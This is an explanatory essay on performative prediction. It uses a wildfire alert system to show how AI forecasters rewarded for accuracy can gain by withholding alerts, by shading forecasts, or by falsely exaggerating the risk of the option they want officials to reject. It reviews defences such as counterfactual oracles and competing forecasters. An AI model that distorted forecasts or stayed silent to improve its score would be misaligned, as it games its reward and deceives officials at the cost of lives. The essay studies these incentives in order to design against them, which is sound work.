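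This reward is higher when the outcome is more certain, whether that outcome is good or bad. In the earlier examples, evacuation lowers the town's risk from 10% to 2%, so evacuation earns the higher reward. But if the risk without an alert is 98%, an alert scores better only if it brings the risk below 2%, so an alert that cut the risk to 3% would score worse than silence.

The problem arises only if the system can influence whether an alert goes out, its score depends on the deaths that actually occur, and its training or selection takes account of how the decision changes the score. If officials sent the alert regardless of the forecast, the system could improve its score only by forecasting better. If developers scored it on whether the fire reached the town, withholding an alert would not improve its score, because an alert to residents does not change the fire's path. If they only fitted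 it to old records, its training would not compare sending an alert with withholding one.

### Why honest forecasts stop earning the best score

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

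As in the retraining examples, the expected squared error for a forecast p and a true chance q is the sum of (p − q)², which measures the forecast's error, and q(1 − q), which measures the event's unpredictability. An honest forecast keeps the first term at zero, but if publishing p changes q, the forecast affects the second term too. A small departure from the honest forecast adds almost nothing to the first term, because the error is squared. But it can lower the second term by an amount proportional to the departure, so a forecaster can usually reduce its expected squared error by being slightly dishonest.

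In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied two ways a forecast might change the chance of an event. Let p be the forecast and b the chance before anyone hears it. In the "drift" model, the chance moves towards the forecast and becomes αp + (1 − α)b, where α measures the forecast's influence. In the "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pulls the chance towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

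Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes b the best forecast to report, unless b is 50% or the event is already certain one way or the other. ("Strictly" means that only the honest forecast would earn the best score if forecasts had no influence.) Penalties for forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting reduce the problem without removing it. For squared error in the drift model, the best-scoring forecast is

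b + α(2b − 1)/(2 − 4α + k)

where k measures the size of the expected penalty. The formula applies when the denominator is positive and the result is between 0 and 1.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that petrol stations will run dry, and α is 0.2. Without audits, the best-scoring forecast is 76.7%, and publishing it raises the true chance to 71.3%. With audits and k at 2.8, the best-scoring forecast falls to 72%. In the reversion model, the forecaster scores better by giving a less extreme probability than the true one. This is closer to the case of the silent alert system, where a forecast of almost certain death would send people out of town and make the outcome harder to predict.

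Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and penalising only misreporting, so that the forecaster gains nothing by moving the outcome. This could suit a human expert on a salary. But the audit that detects misreporting must be more likely to catch forecasts that are further from the truth, so the auditor must already have a good idea of the true risk. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

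Honesty is hard to define here as well. In the reversion model, if b is 90% and the forecaster reports 90%, the true chance falls to 64%. Chan counts that report as honest even though publishing it makes it inaccurate.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, instead call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after it is published, which makes it a fixed point like those in the 1954 papers. They prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a different forecast can score better than the honest one, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. If the response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it expresses complete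 certainty.

The error depends on how much influence the forecast has. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most

s × |p − 0.5|

where s is the most that the true chance can move for each unit of change in the forecast. In the petrol example, s is 0.2 and the forecast is 26.7 points above 50%, so the gap can be at most 5.3 points. The actual gap, between 76.7% and 71.3%, reaches that limit.

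For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that developers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But any such rule must penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near two-thirds but a few cents for one near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, such as no deaths, a few deaths or many, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

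A rule that keeps a system honest can still influence which honest forecast it chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, because readers react to the forecast. For yes-or-no events, the rules that keep errors small also favour either the highest or the lowest accurate forecast, so an honest AI could still have a reason to bring about the run.

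These results assume that the forecaster can predict exactly how people will respond, and the simulations used simple linear responses. A real warning model would estimate its influence much less precisely, so it could not exploit that influence as well.

### Leaving the decision to officials

Developers could have the system forecast the risk with and without an alert, and let officials decide whether to send one. For the severe fire, an honest system would put the risk at 98% without an alert and 50% with one. Officials would send the alert, and the expected error would be 0.25.

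But the system could score better by reporting 98% if no alert is sent and 99% if one is. Officials would then see no reason to send an alert, the 98% forecast would be correct, and nobody would check the 99% forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a similar example, in which a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take another road. It also proves that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. Separating the forecaster from the decision-maker therefore helps only if officials have another way to check the forecast for the option they did not choose.

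Another option is to reward the system for the outcome, for example with 1 point if nobody dies and 0 otherwise. It would then earn an average of 0.02 points by staying silent and 0.5 by issuing an alert. However, the system could earn this reward with inaccurate figures, as long as they led officials to the right decision. The same work on conditional forecasts suggests adding a small bonus for accuracy.

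| Maximum accuracy bonus (all numbers invented) | Total reward with an alert | Total reward with silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 10 points | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The bonus has to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two decisions, so developers need to know roughly how large that difference is. They also have to put a value on every outcome that matters, because a reward that counts only deaths would favour evacuating the town for the slightest reduction in risk.

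Developers could instead correct the accuracy score for how unpredictable the event was, by estimating q(1 − q) from similar cases and subtracting it. Accurate forecasts would then have an expected error of zero with or without an alert. This removes the reward for silence but gives the system no reason to prefer an alert. The correction also requires at least two comparable cases with the same decision about whether to issue an alert, and such cases are rare for deadly fires.

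### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes the benefit of influencing readers. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down a forecast.
2. Most of the time, the system shuts down without a reward, and people then read the forecast.
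3. Occasionally, a random draw triggers an "erasure". Nobody reads the forecast, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores it.

Since only unread forecasts earn a reward, the oracle scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit. For example, a company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if a forecast of 6 were published. As intended, the network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

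For the severe fire, such an oracle would report that a death is 98% likely if no warning is issued, which officials need to know. But to train it on deaths, the agency would have to withhold some forecasts and issue no warnings based on them, which would be indefensible when the risk is that high. The method would also produce little data. If the agency withheld one forecast in 100 and had 100 dangerous days a season, the oracle would learn from about one case a season.

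Officials would also have to avoid replacing an erased forecast with another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's forecast may take into account that they will read the second's answer. But emergency managers without a forecast would certainly look for another.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Nobody has to withhold a real warning, but the forecast is only as good as that model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, does not suit this problem because even a single "no alert" can lead to deaths.

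### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes having two or more systems forecast the result of each possible decision and rewarding each for being more accurate than the others. The rewards always add up to zero. If one system makes the outcome easier to predict, its competitors benefit equally, so it gains nothing.

Suppose two systems, A and B, both forecast a 98% risk if no warning is issued. Officials use the more favourable forecast for each decision, then choose the decision with the lower forecast risk.

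| A's forecast with an alert (all numbers invented) | B's forecast with an alert | Decision | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Alert | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 50% | Alert | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 99% | Silence | 0 | 0 |

If only A exaggerates, officials follow B's forecast and A loses. If both exaggerate, officials stay silent, but either system could gain 0.24 by switching to the honest forecast of 50%. In an equilibrium, no system can gain by changing its forecast alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, officials choose the best decision and the forecasts for that decision are honest.

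Hudson also trained neural networks in a simulated task with eight possible decisions. Without competition, they became more accurate about the chosen decision but less accurate about the alternatives, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competition, the results kept improving, even when a network competed against a copy of itself.

The proof assumes that every system estimates the risks correctly, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that a market of 1,000 agents built on the same language model was equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Hudson's argument about incentives still holds for copies. But if both copies wrongly predicted that an alert would be useless, officials would see no disagreement and would not issue the alert. Using the more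 favourable forecast is also risky, because officials would follow a system that mistakenly rated a burning road as safe.

### Fixed records and hidden incentives

Training only on past records can miss how people will respond to the new model, though it seems the simplest remedy because a forecast can't change outcomes that have already happened. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail.

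An incentive to change the outcome can also return when developers select among trained models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm behaves as if it did not. In one test, a model predicted two random numbers, and the best guess for each was 0. However, guessing more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training minimized only the current error, so the model kept guessing close to 0.

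Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many models learn side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to make the higher guess, even though the researchers measured error as before. The selection step rewarded models whose earlier guesses had made their later task easier.

An agency could create the same incentive without noticing. Suppose a state tries ten alert systems in similar counties and each year replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. A system that happened to stay silent in the deadliest fires would have an expected error of 0.02 in those fires, compared with 0.25 for systems that sent alerts. The state would copy it to more counties, even if developers had trained every system on fixed records.

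Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the models between parallel copies of the task, so that one model's manipulation would benefit the next model to arrive. This worked well in their simplest tests, though some manipulation remained when the population was small and selection was frequent. It did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests more. The method assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which would be hard to ensure in neighbouring counties.

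Hudson points out that a model trained only on past data might also behave differently once it is in use and can recognise that its forecasts affect events. Hudson did not observe this happening.

### Tests on language models

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better when they bet fictional money. Accuracy was 81.5% with the bets, 2.4 percentage points higher than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment addresses only part of the problem, because the models could not gain by changing the outcome.

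In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models traded in a simulated asset market and affected the prices they were trying to predict. When Gemini-3-Flash traded alongside five Qwen3-14B agents, it found a strategy that earned more money but made the market more volatile. This shows that a model can do well on its own measure while making conditions worse for others, though not that the model set out to cause volatility.

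Using forecasts to choose which AI experiments to run is a closer parallel to alert decisions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested how well five leading models could predict the effect of research ideas on a system's score. The best, Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results, and the models showed no sign of being too optimistic about their own ideas. But the outcomes of all these experiments were already known, so the forecasts did not determine which ideas were run. If a laboratory ran only the ideas a model recommended and rewarded it for accuracy on those, the model could increase its reward by rejecting ideas whose results were hard to predict. The laboratory could prevent this by also running some rejected ideas at random. This would use extra computing time, but overriding alert decisions at random in an emergency could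 lead to deaths.

### The true risk or the figure that makes people leave

Officials also face a choice between accuracy and results when they write a warning. One county emergency manager used an AI chatbot to make and then publish a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, hoping to focus attention on the county's risk. A meteorologist told Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, about the graphic shortly after Hurricane Isaias struck the US Gulf Coast in October 2026. Myers told Bittle that it "did what he wanted it to do" but was inaccurate. Her account is second-hand and does not establish how the public responded.

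The best argument for publishing a persuasive figure is that any published figure affects what people do, so officials are choosing an outcome whether they mean to or not. In the gradual version of the canyon town example, insisting on the accurate figure would improve the agency's record, but more people would die. An alert is also meant to protect people, so a scientist's standard of accuracy may be the wrong one for it.

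The best argument for reporting the true figure is that officials do not know every household's situation. A person who depends on medical equipment, or whose only road out runs through dry forest, needs to know the real risk to decide whether leaving is safer than staying. Other agencies may also use the figure to place crews and buses, so exaggerating the danger in one town could take help away from another.

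Much of this conflict disappears if officials publish the canyon town's two-part forecast, which is true and includes the figure that persuades everyone to leave. The conflict remains when the true risk is too low to persuade everyone to leave. Suppose the share of people who leave rises in proportion to the stated risk and reaches 100% only when the stated risk is 20%.

| What residents hear (all numbers invented) | Share who leave | Days with a death, out of 100 |
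|---|---|---|
| True figure of 10% | 50% | 6 |
| Exaggerated figure of 20% | 100% | 2 |
| 20%, after residents learn to halve official figures | 50% | 6 |
| 10%, after residents learn to halve official figures | 25% | 8 |

Exaggeration prevents deaths on four days in 100 until residents notice it. After that, exaggerated warnings work no better than accurate ones did originally, and accurate warnings become less effective. Loss of trust could increase the damage. An agency that expects to issue more than a few warnings therefore has good reason to publish the true risks of staying and leaving, and to persuade people through clear instructions, early notice and help with transport. In a single fire, more people could still die under this policy than if the agency had exaggerated without being noticed.

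The Isaias graphic is harder to defend than a rounded-up probability because it gave false information about where the danger was. People outside the marked area could have concluded they were safe. Asking a chatbot for something that gets attention has the opposite weakness to rewarding accuracy alone, because a false picture may satisfy the request.

AI can make an alert more persuasive without changing the facts. PreventionWeb gives a simulated alert about an ammonia leak that tells everyone in the "ERZ" to begin "SIP protocols". A plain instruction to stay indoors would be just as accurate and easier to follow. *CrisiText* (Gonella, 2025) describes a dataset for training models to write crisis warnings. It pairs events in a crisis with a warning that follows experts' written guidelines, along with three less suitable versions. Training on it rewards a model for following those guidelines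 rather than for how many people leave.

Clear wording makes factual checks more important. University of Texas researchers found that people often considered AI-written emergency messages more credible than those written by humans, according to Texas Connect (2025). If so, people may also be more likely to believe an AI's mistakes. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is already widespread. Testers should measure whether readers understand the danger as well as whether they act, because a test that counted only departures would reward exaggeration. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly measures both changes in belief and actions such as signing a petition.

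### Where there is no agreed goal or visible hazard

Emergency agencies have two advantages over many other users of AI forecasts. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal of reducing deaths, and the hazard can often be observed separately from the response. An agency can therefore reward a model for predicting where a fire will go and judge the alerts by whether they reduce harm. Krueger and colleagues give the similar example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. Its designers want the warnings to prevent the collisions it predicts.

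News recommendation has neither advantage. A system can improve its predictions by narrowing readers' interests, and people disagree about what those interests should be. It also has no equivalent of the fire, because it predicts the same preferences it influences. Price forecasts have a similar problem, since they can move the price and benefit some traders at the expense of others.

Forecasts of political and social events may also influence what they predict. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that forecasts by skilled forecasters, who increasingly use AI, could become self-fulfilling, and recommends using them to guide decisions rather than treating the predicted outcomes as fixed. But a government that wants to reward a forecaster for good results must first decide which results are good. Where people disagree about that, competition between forecasters may still discourage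 manipulation because it does not require anyone to value each outcome in advance, although someone must still decide what to do with the forecasts.
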